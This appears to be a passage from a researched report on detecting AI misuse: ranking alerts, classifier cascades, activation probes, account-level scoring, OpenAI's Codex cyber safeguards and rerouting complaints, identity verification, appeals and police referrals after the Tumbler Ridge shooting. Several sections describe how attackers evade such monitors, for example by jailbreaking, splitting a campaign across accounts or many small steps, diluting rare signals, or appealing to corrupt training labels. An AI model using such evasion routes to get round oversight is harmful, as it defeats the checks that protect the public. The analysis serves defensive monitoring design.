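Uetz and colleagues tested ways of ranking alerts so that analysts can start with the riskiest and continue until they run out of time. Their scores combined five signs of an attack. An alert scored higher if the rule behind it had a high severity level, if it was rare or irregular, or if the same machine had recently produced many alerts or many different kinds of alert. Across eight datasets, the combined score had an average AUROC of 92%, compared with 72% for severity level alone. However, good ordering far down the list also raises AUROC, even though a small team never reaches those alerts.

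Freitas and colleagues directly measured the highest-ranked incidents in the system that ranks incidents for Microsoft Defender, a security product. Tens of thousands of customers use this feature. The system scores each incident by adding up its warning signs. Rare signs count for more, and each repeat of the same sign adds less than the last. Security researchers also adjusted the weights, mostly to reduce the influence of rare but unimportant signs.

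For the evaluation, experts read the entire incident queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing any scores and chose the 20 incidents in each queue that deserved attention first. The table shows how much of each method's top ten matched the experts' top ten.

| Ranking | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| Most recent first | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
| Highest severity | 52.1% |
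| Rarity and repetition only | 78.6% |
| Full Microsoft system | 92.8% |

"Precision" here means agreement with experts about urgency. A real attack can be a low priority if its impact is small, so the figures don't show how many attacks the system found or how much damage it prevented. The result is still good evidence that severity labels alone are a poor way to order a queue.

A more elaborate model can also do worse than a simple count. *CT0* (2026) tested a language model on about 1.6 million alerts, grouped by machine, type of alert and five-minute period. If reviewers could check 25% of the groups, the model's ranking would show them only 6.0% of the groups that belonged to attacks. Ranking by number of alerts would show them 42.4%, and random selection about 25%, so the model tended to rank attacks below other activity. The model received only the type of alert and a rough count,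 and the paper limits its negative finding to this kind of input.

A ranking with high precision can still leave threats unread. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compared three methods that each selected 32 clusters of similar alerts. Harmless alerts made up 0%, 0.7% and 4.1% of the selections, yet the three methods selected almost entirely different clusters. A team using one method would have missed threats that the others ranked at the top. The evidence is weak, partly because about half of the alerts in the test were real threats and the method that selected no harmless alerts had an AUROC of 49% on single alerts, slightly worse than guessing.

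These findings may not hold for AI misuse. A network attack often sets off several alerts on one machine, so their number and variety are useful signals, but a dangerous question may be a single message. People who misuse a model can also learn which requests get reviewed. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) treats alert ranking as a game between a defender and an attacker, and computes a strategy for each in response to the other. It tests this approach on intrusion and fraud detection. Freitas and colleagues mention a simpler attack, in which someone triggers a warning sign so often that it no longer counts as rare.

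### Cascades with two thresholds

A cascade with two thresholds clears cases with low scores, acts on those with high scores, and sends only the ones in between to a reviewer or a classifier that uses more compute. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a similar system in network security that closes harmless alerts and escalates critical ones by imitating analysts' past decisions.

The two thresholds follow from the costs. Suppose that a miss costs 180 times as much as a wrongful refusal, that a review costs a tenth as much as a wrongful refusal, and that reviewers are always right. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are

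let it through: 180p

refuse it: 1 − p

review it: 0.1.

Review has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.056% and 90%. Without reviewers, the developer would use a single threshold of 0.55%. The review band extends about half a percentage point below that threshold and almost 90 points above it. With a symmetric band from 0.05% to 1.05%, the system would automatically refuse some requests that are almost 99% likely to be harmless.

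Reviewers' mistakes narrow the band. If they miss a fifth of the harmful requests they read, a review costs 0.1 + 36p, and the band runs from 0.069% to 2.4%. Above 2.4%, the developer does better to refuse without review, because an unreliable reviewer may allow a harmful request. If the band still contains more cases than the team can read, the developer can raise the assumed cost of a review until the team can read them all. With perfect reviewers and a cost of 0.5, for example, the band shrinks to between 0.28% and 50%.

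### Probes as a first filter

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studied how well a probe can screen conversations before a more compute-intensive classifier processes them. The probe is meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. This category is much broader than misuse because it includes ordinary medical and investment advice.

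The researchers had GPT-4o write examples of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, then trained probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, mental-health texts, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too. The researchers removed ambiguous cases and balanced the sets so that half of each was high-stakes.

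The best probes had an average AUROC above 91%, about as good as monitors based on medium-sized language models, and used about a millionth of the computing. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where false alarms affect users directly. If one in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, a classifier with the probe's error rates would flag about 10,000 of every million exchanges, and only 43 of those flagged would be harmful. That is far too many flags for most review teams, but acceptable for a filter that only passes cases to another program.

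In the cascade, a language model also scored the cases where the probe was least certain, and the system averaged the two scores. For most of the language models, this performed as well as the model alone with a third to a half of the computing. For example, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters did as well when it scored only 40% of the cases, with the probe's help, as when it scored all of them alone. The cascade didn't beat the strongest language model but came close with much less computing.

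McKenzie and colleagues defined the uncertain cases as those closest to the median probe score, because the probe's scores were not calibrated well enough to use 50% as the midpoint. This was sensible on their test sets, where half of the cases were high-stakes and the median therefore fell near the boundary between the two groups. In live traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is harmless. Sending the middle 40% to the language model would cover the 30th to the 70th percentile, while nearly all harmful exchanges would probably score higher. The language model would then review mostly harmless conversations, and the probe alone would classify almost every harmful one. Anthropic's two-stage screening avoids this by passing on the most suspicious exchanges, and Google's cascade for cyberattacks, which passed on about 8% of prompts, used thresholds on the probe's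 score.

Even a first filter needs testing on the traffic it will screen. The probe classified a harmless question about a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency". It also gave lower scores to some harmful requests hidden among harmless ones, such as a request for a Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting to the training data improved the probe's results, so labelling such examples may be worth a few hours of a reviewer's time.

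### Dividing cases among reviewers

Reviewers differ in skill, and even the best can read only some of the cases. "Learning to defer" systems are trained to predict whether the classifier or a person is more likely to be right about a case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a team in which each member has a daily limit on cases.

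The DeCCaF system uses two models. One estimates the probability of fraud, and the other estimates each analyst's chance of judging a given case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected cost without exceeding any analyst's limit. The second model needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is usually all a company has.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real applications. A first classifier raised alerts, and DeCCaF divided them roughly equally among nine simulated analysts and a second classifier. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, with a miss counted as 1. The cost ratios are rounded.

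| False-alarm rate of first classifier | Cost ratio | Reject all | Second classifier alone | Random assignment | Earlier method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
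| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, but in the first row DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. At a cost ratio of 88, the model of the analysts' skill, which is the method's central component, ranked their correct and incorrect decisions worse than chance. This setting is the most relevant to misuse, where high cost ratios are typical.

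The analysts were simulated by formulas with built-in error patterns that real reviewers may not share. The simulation also left out fatigue and assumed that every case took up the same amount of an analyst's capacity. Most importantly, the researchers knew which applications were fraudulent, whereas a developer looking for misuse rarely learns whether a user went on to cause harm. The developer's training data would therefore consist of reviewers' opinions, making it hard to tell which reviewer was right.

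### What weakens review

Too many false alarms make reviewers worse at their work. Marwah and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore or dismiss all alarms. They recommend watching precision, because a false-alarm rate that sounds low can still mean a heavy workload. A's rate is only 0.5%, but its reviewers would read about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, compared with about seven for B's reviewers.

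Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of harmful exchanges in B's queue but only 60% in A's, where almost everything is harmless. They would confirm about 67 of the 70 harmful exchanges that B flagged and 57 of the 95 that A flagged, so A would do worse even if the developer hired enough people to read every flag. These percentages are invented, and good measurements are hard to find. Ndichu and colleagues define fatigue partly as a fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift, but the evidence they cite for this is analysts' and practitioners' accounts of their own work.

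Reviewers may also defer to the score. Citing earlier research, Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts skim alerts by severity and rely too heavily on the ratings their tools provide. In Microsoft's data, users kept the system's default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions. They may have kept it because it worked well or because they never questioned it. If reviewers simply confirm high scores and clear low ones, the review takes time but changes no decisions. A developer can check for this by hiding the score in a random sample of cases and comparing the verdicts with those on similar cases where reviewers saw it.

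Reviewers also disagree with each other. When McKenzie and colleagues had people label conversations, their labels sometimes matched GPT-4o's more closely than one another's. A second reading can catch mistakes, but it takes reviewers' time. If each reviewer independently misses a fifth of harmful cases, a second reading of the long case from the earlier example prevents 0.016 units of harm per minute, while a first reading of the short case prevents 0.12. A busy team should therefore read new cases first and use second readings mainly on a small sample, to measure how often reviewers disagree.

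Comparing analysts by their error rates can be unfair. Alves and colleagues point out that an assignment system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose results then look worse than they should. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide better data for retraining.

### The cases nobody reads

Developers can use reviewers' verdicts to train the next classifier, but only reviewed cases have verdicts. If a team reads everything B flags, it labels 70 harmful exchanges and never sees the other 30. B's recall would be 100% if measured only on the reviewed cases. If the developer treats all unflagged exchanges as harmless, the next classifier also learns from 30 harmful examples with the wrong label. It will tend to find and miss the same kinds of misuse as B.

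The classifier's inputs can hide a similar feedback loop. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the category the security software gave each alert predicted the analysts' verdicts with an AUROC of 99.5%. The category may just be very informative. But if the organisation had adjusted the categories to match earlier verdicts, a classifier that uses them would partly repeat the analysts' old habits. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule.

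Freitas and colleagues avoided the problem in their evaluation by having experts read whole queues, which held roughly 100 incidents each, judging by the 9.5% that a random ranking achieved. Nobody can read a million exchanges a day, but reviewers can read a random sample of the unflagged ones. This is the only direct way to estimate how much misuse the classifier misses, and it takes a lot of time when base rates are low. With B, a full-time reviewer spending two minutes on each exchange would need about seven months to read the roughly 33,000 exchanges needed to find one miss. Estimating the number of misses to within 50% would require finding about 15 of them, which would take one person roughly ten years.

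A small audit that finds no misses is only weak evidence that misses are rare. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and all are harmless, there could still be about 300 misses per million, ten times B's rate. However, a small audit can detect a large failure. If a new jailbreak raised the harmful share of unflagged exchanges to one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful exchange.

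Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 20 of B's 30 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges. A reviewer would find one miss for every 500 exchanges there, compared with one for every 99,000 or so among the rest. The developer can then estimate the total number of misses by weighting each sampled exchange by one divided by its chance of selection. But an exchange that uses a new jailbreak might score very low, so part of the sample should still come from all unflagged traffic.

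The ranking rule would never select these audits. A random unflagged exchange has about a 0.003% chance of being harmful, so at the average severity of 4.6, reading it prevents about 0.00007 units of harm per minute. That is roughly 2,000 times less than for the short case. Audits provide information about the classifier, but the rule doesn't include that benefit. The developer therefore has to reserve time for audits in advance and accept that reviewers will read private conversations that are nearly all harmless.

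## Scoring requests, outputs and accounts

A reviewer or a classifier can judge a single request, a single answer, the two together, or everything one account has done. The same conversation can be harmless at one level and harmful at another, so a developer has to choose the unit of scoring before counting misses and false alarms.

### What each unit can show

The correct label for a request is "harmful" if the user seems to want help with serious harm, whatever the model then answers. But people with opposite aims can send the same words. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of an access programme for security work, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send before fixing a product and an attacker might send before breaking into one. Training can't enable a classifier to separate two identical requests, so it can at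 best estimate what share of the people who send those words mean harm.

An output shows the help the model actually gave, so a refusal is harmless even if the request was malicious. An exchange includes both the request and the output, so a labeller can judge whether the answer gave the user what they wanted, even in code words.

An account shows a pattern over time, and its label describes what the user is doing overall. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concludes that the most serious cyber risk is "best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns". It also calls under-studied the danger that an attacker could split a campaign into many small steps that each look like low-risk work.

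The table gives the correct labels for four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Request | Output | Exchange | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker asks for malware and the model refuses | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| A student asks how an old attack worked and the model adds working attack code | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
| A hired tester asks for an attack on a client's server and gets it | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
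| An attacker splits a break-in into 50 ordinary programming questions | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |

Miss rates for requests, outputs and accounts are therefore not comparable. If the model refuses to write malware, raising no flag is correct for an output classifier but a miss for a request classifier. A developer also can't label an account by copying the labels of its exchanges, because that would mislabel the hired tester and the patient attacker.

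OpenAI tested one monitor on both user prompts and model responses. The test cases were deliberately hard, and included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and security work on the border between low and high risk. On prompts, the monitor had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%. On responses, its recall was 88.8% and its precision was 24.1%, or about three false alarms for each correct flag. Neither precision figure describes ordinary traffic. Recall may have been higher on responses because they reveal more than prompts do, but the two test sets may also have differed in difficulty and in their share of harmful cases.

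### How false alarms build up

A false-alarm rate per exchange says little about how many people get a false alarm. If a harmless user has n exchanges, each with false-alarm rate p, the chance that none of them triggers a flag is (1 − p)^n when the exchanges are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here is the result for the two invented classifiers, A and B.

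| Exchanges per user | Classifier B (0.05%) | Classifier A (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | almost 100% |

With B, about 39% of harmless users get at least one false alarm in 1,000 exchanges. Someone who works with a coding agent all day could reach 1,000 exchanges fairly quickly. To keep the share of users affected at 1%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% per exchange, one-fiftieth of B's. By the formula given earlier, checking a rate that low would take about 300,000 independent harmless exchanges.

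Real exchanges are not independent. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the chance of at least one false alarm can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. For B and 1,000 exchanges, the limits are 0.05% and 50%. The average is half a false alarm per user in every case, but dependence changes how those alarms are distributed among users. At the lower limit, one user in 2,000 gets a false alarm on every exchange and everyone else gets none.

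Traffic probably lies some way towards that lower limit, because people return to the same subjects. Suppose that 1% of users work in security or biology and have a false-alarm rate of 4%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.01%. The overall rate is still 0.05%. After 1,000 exchanges each, only about 10% of all users have had a false alarm, compared with 39% before, but nearly every specialist has had one. Specialists average 40 each and receive 80% of all false alarms, because the classifier responds to vocabulary they ordinarily use. A programmer whose project contains one suspicious-looking file may also get repeated false alarms, since a coding agent can read that file dozens of times.

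Correct flags build up too, which is the main reason to score accounts. If a misuser sends five harmful requests and B has a 70% chance of catching each, it has a 99.8% chance of catching at least one. This calculation is less reliable than the one for false alarms, because an attacker with a working jailbreak may get all five through.

However, searching for a jailbreak can itself leave traces. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a single-message jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded for 77.8% of the test requests. An account score can count the failed attempts, which are left out when a classifier judges each exchange separately. OpenAI's case for releasing the model relies partly on catching people this way after they have succeeded.

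### Combining flags into an account score

The simplest account score is the highest score of any exchange in the account. It suits harms so severe that one clear case is enough to act on. But this score can never fall, so each further exchange is another chance for a harmless user to get a high score by mistake. Acting whenever the account score exceeds B's threshold would affect the same 39% of users.

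Scoring an account by its number of flags keeps one mistaken flag from deciding the outcome, but the number still rises with use. Dividing it by the number of exchanges corrects for this, though a new user whose only exchange is flagged then has a flag rate of 100%.

A decaying sum gives old flags less weight:

new sum = old sum × decay factor + new flags.

If the weight of a flag halves every seven days, a burst of flags scores higher than the same number spread over a month. But an attacker who triggers only one flag every two weeks never scores above 1.33, however long the campaign lasts.

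A probability update starts from the share of users who are misusers and revises it after every exchange:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result from a misuser / chance of it from a harmless user).

Suppose that 1% of users are misusers and that 1% of a misuser's exchanges are harmful, which matches the invented traffic if every user sends the same number of exchanges. B then flags about 0.75% of a misuser's exchanges and 0.05% of a harmless user's. Each flag multiplies the odds that a user is a misuser by about 15, and each unflagged exchange multiplies them by about 0.993.

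The table applies the four methods to a month of invented activity. The heavy user's and the specialist's flags are spread evenly over the month, while the attacker's all fall on the last day. In the final column, the same attacker splits the same work across four accounts.

| | Heavy user | Security specialist | Attacker, one account | Attacker, each of four accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
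| Highest score | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 or lower |
| Number of flags | 5 | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Decaying sum | 1.6 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of misuse | almost 0% | almost 100% | 99% | 10% |

The maximum and the count both rank the heavy user as more suspicious than the attacker. The decaying sum and the probability update correctly rank the attacker above the heavy user. All four methods rank the harmless specialist as the most suspicious.

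The probability update goes wrong because it assumes that harmless users have a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, when the rate for this specialist is 4%. At 4%, a harmless specialist would be expected to produce 40 flags in 1,000 exchanges, and the probability of misuse falls from 1% to about 0.6%. A developer therefore needs separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of work. Repeated flags from one file should also count roughly as one piece of evidence, because the update otherwise treats each flag as independent evidence.

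Splitting the work across accounts defeats every method, since no account score can combine evidence from accounts that the developer hasn't linked. The probability update is also weak because harmless activity lowers the estimate. If the attacker with one account also sent 1,000 harmless messages and none triggered a flag, the estimate would drop from 99% to about 10%.

The threshold for acting on an account differs from the threshold for a request because the consequences of a mistake differ. Suppose a suspension lasts a week, during which a harmless user would have had 100 exchanges and a misuser would have got two harmful answers past the classifier. If one miss counts as much as 180 refusals, the suspension is worthwhile when the probability of misuse exceeds 100/(100 + 360), or about 22%. The four split accounts, at 10% each, would stay open. If the user would have had 2,500 exchanges,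 the threshold is about 87%. A developer should therefore want more evidence before suspending a heavy user, even though most simple scores reach their limit sooner for such users.

### Rerouting and account limits at OpenAI

OpenAI combined several of these units when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent Codex, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

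A fast classifier first checks whether content concerns cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of such content. It passes flagged content to a second monitor, a reasoning model that decides whether the content is low-risk security work, high-risk work with legitimate uses, or a harmful action such as stealing credentials. OpenAI accepts reduced precision here in exchange for high recall. Flagged sessions also add strikes to the account's record, and human experts review some of the high-risk cases. The user may receive a warning, lose access to the advanced cyber capabilities, or be suspended or banned.

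The most visible response was rerouting. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page for Codex, the system sends high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. Anthropic's classifiers trigger a similar fallback. At first, the checks worked mostly at the account level. Users with restricted accounts could regain access to the newer model by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, which required proof of identity.

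Within a week, people who said they were doing ordinary programming complained in *Ask HN* style posts and support forums that they had lost the model they had chosen. They based their complaints on individual experience, but one was unusually concrete.

In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), posted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a user described getting slower and different answers on 12 February. They turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response. They later wrote that the rerouting had returned even after they had verified their identity. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a participant complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out.

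These posts show that some users believed the system had wrongly flagged them, but not how many users it did wrongly flag. OpenAI acknowledged that it might occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to security, and expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". A very small portion of traffic can still involve many users, as the 39% for classifier B illustrates. Only an early test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice when requests were rerouted, though OpenAI promised notices in the other versions within days. Until then, most users would have had to check their logs to find out.

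OpenAI also said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. A false alarm would then affect only one of a harmless user's answers, instead of every answer until the restriction ends. But request-level checks alone let an attacker start over with every message, so the strikes remain useful for the worst patterns.

Complaints continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, lists unverified reports up to April, including one from a user who was reorganising the interface of their own program.

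For companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API, the unit can be a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the later models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, explains that a customer can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the customer sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. If 1% of users are misusers, an app with 100 users has a 63% chance of including at least one, and everyone else could lose the service as a result.

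OpenAI runs additional checks on individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain. The page gives no reason, but a developer that keeps no history presumably has less data for scoring accounts.

### Identity verification as evidence

Identity verification changes the base rate of attackers for the same request, because legitimate specialists are more likely than attackers to complete the check. Suppose that 10,000 people send the same high-risk security request, 100 of them attackers, and that 90% of the specialists but only 10% of the attackers pass. Attackers then make up about 0.1% of the people who pass and 8% of those who don't, compared with 1% of the whole group.

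| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 8,910 | 990 |
| Attackers | 10 | 90 |
| Share who are attackers | 0.11% | 8.3% |

At a cost ratio of 180, the threshold is 0.55%. Without verification, the developer should flag the request for everyone, since 1% of the senders are attackers, which is above the threshold. With verification, the developer can answer the verified users and flag only the rest, which removes 90% of the false alarms. Better analysis of the text alone could not have achieved this reduction.

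Requests from the 990 specialists who did not verify now look eight times as suspicious as before. If only half of the specialists verified, 4,950 would remain in the unverified group. The attackers' share there would be 1.8%, still above the threshold, so all 4,950 would keep getting false alarms. How well verification works therefore depends heavily on how many honest people can and will verify.

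Some users will have good reasons to refuse verification, which ties sensitive conversations to a legal name and gives identity documents to another company whose security may fail. A student, an independent researcher or someone without accepted documents may find it harder to qualify than an employee of a large security firm. OpenAI recognised that joining "may not be a good fit for everyone" and said it wanted very few users to need the programme. According to OpenAI, approval doesn't include an exemption from data storage, so a team that needs one, for example because it works on a client's confidential code, has to arrange it separately.

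A verified identity is also only evidence about who someone is. OpenAI expects its vetting to be a significant but imperfect obstacle, and it warns that banned users may return under new identities. It continues to monitor verified users and can remove those who frequently seek help with harmful actions. The later programme limits approval further. Approval for Daybreak Blue, one level of access, covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, and the more specialised Daybreak Red needs separate approval. These limits reduce the damage if an attacker obtains or steals a trusted account.

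Verification also helps account scoring by making it harder to split work across accounts. If the developer can tell that four accounts belong to one person, it can combine their flags, and the estimate in the earlier example rises from 10% to 99%. Linking accounts also lets the developer follow honest users across accounts they may have kept separate for privacy.

### Appeals as a source of labels

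In a successful appeal, someone reviews an account that the classifier labeled harmful and corrects the label using more information. A hired tester, for example, can show a contract that the classifier did not have. OpenAI tells API customers to contact support if they believe a restriction is mistaken and need access back before its seven-day period ends. Codex users can report a wrongly rerouted request with a feedback command. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* quotes a GitHub reply to one such complaint, in which OpenAI collaborators said the report would help them tune the classifier.

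Appeals greatly undercount false alarms. Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 accounts, of which 900 are harmless. If 100 of the harmless users appeal and 95 succeed, the developer learns of 95 mistakes and might conclude that about 90% of its suspensions were right, when the true figure is 10%. Many people will wait out a seven-day restriction instead of appealing, and people who don't know that their requests were rerouted can't contest it. To estimate precision, the developer should review a random sample of all suspended accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

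Misses never appear in appeals, because nobody complains that a system failed to stop them. A classifier retrained only on successful appeals is therefore corrected only for flagging cases it should have allowed. It will tend to flag fewer cases like the ones people appeal, and some attacks resemble those cases. Attackers can appeal too, and each one who persuades a reviewer adds a wrong label to the training data.

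Evidence about misses has to come from people who look for them. In one exercise described by OpenAI, testers spent 2,151 hours searching for content that the reasoning monitor should have blocked. They submitted 279 reports, and two expert labellers agreed that 132 of these were misses, or about one for every 16 hours of work. A user can report a false alarm in about a minute. A developer that adjusts its classifier to whatever evidence arrives will therefore get evidence for loosening it much faster than evidence for tightening it, whether or not false alarms do more harm than misses.

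## Judging whether a person is a threat

To block a request, a developer only has to judge whether a text is harmful, but to report someone to the police, it has to judge whether that person will do harm. Labellers can label a text the day they read it, but they can't label a person until later, if ever.

### A label that lies in the future

A developer first has to choose a kind of harm and a period, because "Is this user dangerous?" has no definite answer, while "Will this user try to kill someone within 30 days?" does. The choice of period can change the label, since someone who attacks after eight months is dangerous under a one-year definition but not a 30-day one.

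Even after the period ends, the developer rarely learns whether the person was violent. A school shooting makes the news, but an unreported assault looks the same in the data as no assault.

The response may also change the outcome.

| | Would attack if left alone | Would not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does nothing | Attack (a miss) | No attack (correct) |
| Developer tells the police | Attack prevented, or attack anyway | No attack (a false alarm) |

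If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or the person may never have planned one. Precision and recall depend on what people would have done without the visit, which nobody observes. A developer who trains the next classifier on observed outcomes will label every successful referral as a false alarm, so the classifier will learn to give low scores to people like those the referrals stopped.

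A referral can also fail to prevent an attack. The man who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024 had been referred three times to Prevent, the British anti-terrorism programme, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. A public inquiry found that the authorities could and should have stopped him.

### Ten dangerous people among a million users

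Suppose that 10 of a million users are dangerous, and that a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Then

true flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags = 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000.

Precision is about 0.9%, so more than 99% of flagged people are harmless. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.0009% of harmless users, or one in 111,000. If only one user in a million is dangerous, which may be closer to the true rate for mass shootings, the original classifier raises about 1,100 false flags for every true one.

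Human reviewers can improve on this. If they keep eight of the nine true flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones, 58 people remain flagged, and eight of them (14%) are dangerous. But the reviewers see the same conversations as the classifier, and they can't check whether the user owns a gun.

Low precision alone doesn't show that the developer should stay silent. Let r be the number of wrongful police visits that are as bad as one unprevented attack, and e the chance that a visit prevents the attack. Elkan's general formula then gives

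threshold = 1 / (1 + e × r).

If a visit to a would-be attacker prevents the attack one time in four, referring all 1,009 flagged people is worthwhile when an attack is worse than about 444 wrongful visits. Many people would accept that number of wrongful visits to prevent one school shooting.

The calculation fails at scale because it assumes that each visit is equally effective however many the police have to make. A service with 500 million users and the same rates would produce 500,000 false referrals. If the police could only glance at each one, and the chance of prevention fell to one in 100, the break-even point would rise to about 11,000 wrongful visits. YouTube's head of UK public policy similarly told the Southport inquiry that reporting every removed case of hate speech would be impractical. Hate speech is a much broader category than threats to kill, so his argument is better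 support for a narrow referral standard than for making no referrals.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers.

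About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, which draws on the same reporting, some thought the conversations signaled real violence to come and argued for contacting the police. OpenAI decided against it. The Decoder and Mint attribute the decision to the company's leaders, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) attributes it to the group of employees.

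OpenAI banned the account. Its vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

On 10 February 2026, the person behind the account carried out a mass shooting centred on the secondary school in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The shooting killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

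The classifier flagged the account eight months before the attack. The miss came later, partly because reviewers had to judge whether violence was imminent. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, they may have predicted correctly, because no attack followed in that time. A standard that covers only imminent violence will exclude people who take most of a year to act.

The ban was also a poor substitute for a referral. It disabled one account but did nothing about the person's access to weapons, and it ended the conversations that OpenAI could most easily connect with the earlier warning.

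The decision is hard to judge by its outcome alone, because other accounts looked similar and no violence is known to have followed. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school, then had ChatGPT act out a shooting there. OpenAI didn't report him either, and employees know of no violence by him since. Deciding whether the June 2025 account deserved a referral requires knowing how many accounts like these belong to people who go on to attack. Two cases are too few to show that, and so are the ten or so that OpenAI's staff reportedly reviewed in summer 2025 when they met to settle the criteria.

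### A looser standard

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. O'Leary explained that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

This is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because the people applying them knew what the user had done. A better test would have reviewers judge the June 2025 conversations mixed with conversations from similar users, without knowing which user became an attacker. O'Leary dated the consultation with mental health and policing experts to several months before her letter, so the revision may have begun before the attack.

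OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the full procedure. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. They refer the few cases with signs of serious real-world harm for a more detailed investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". O'Leary's account of the 2025 decision refers to planning. The standard now refers to risk instead, but the risk must still be "imminent".

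OpenAI has not said what probability this standard requires. If it meant a 10% chance of an attack, and a police visit prevented one attack in four, the formula above would give an r of 36, so an attack would count as only 36 times as bad as a wrongful visit. At an r of 10,000, the threshold would be 0.04%, a risk that hardly anyone would call credible and imminent. Either the standard gives far too little weight to the victims, or it protects something that r leaves out, such as a right not to face the police over words that will almost certainly not lead to an attack.

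### What the referral counts show

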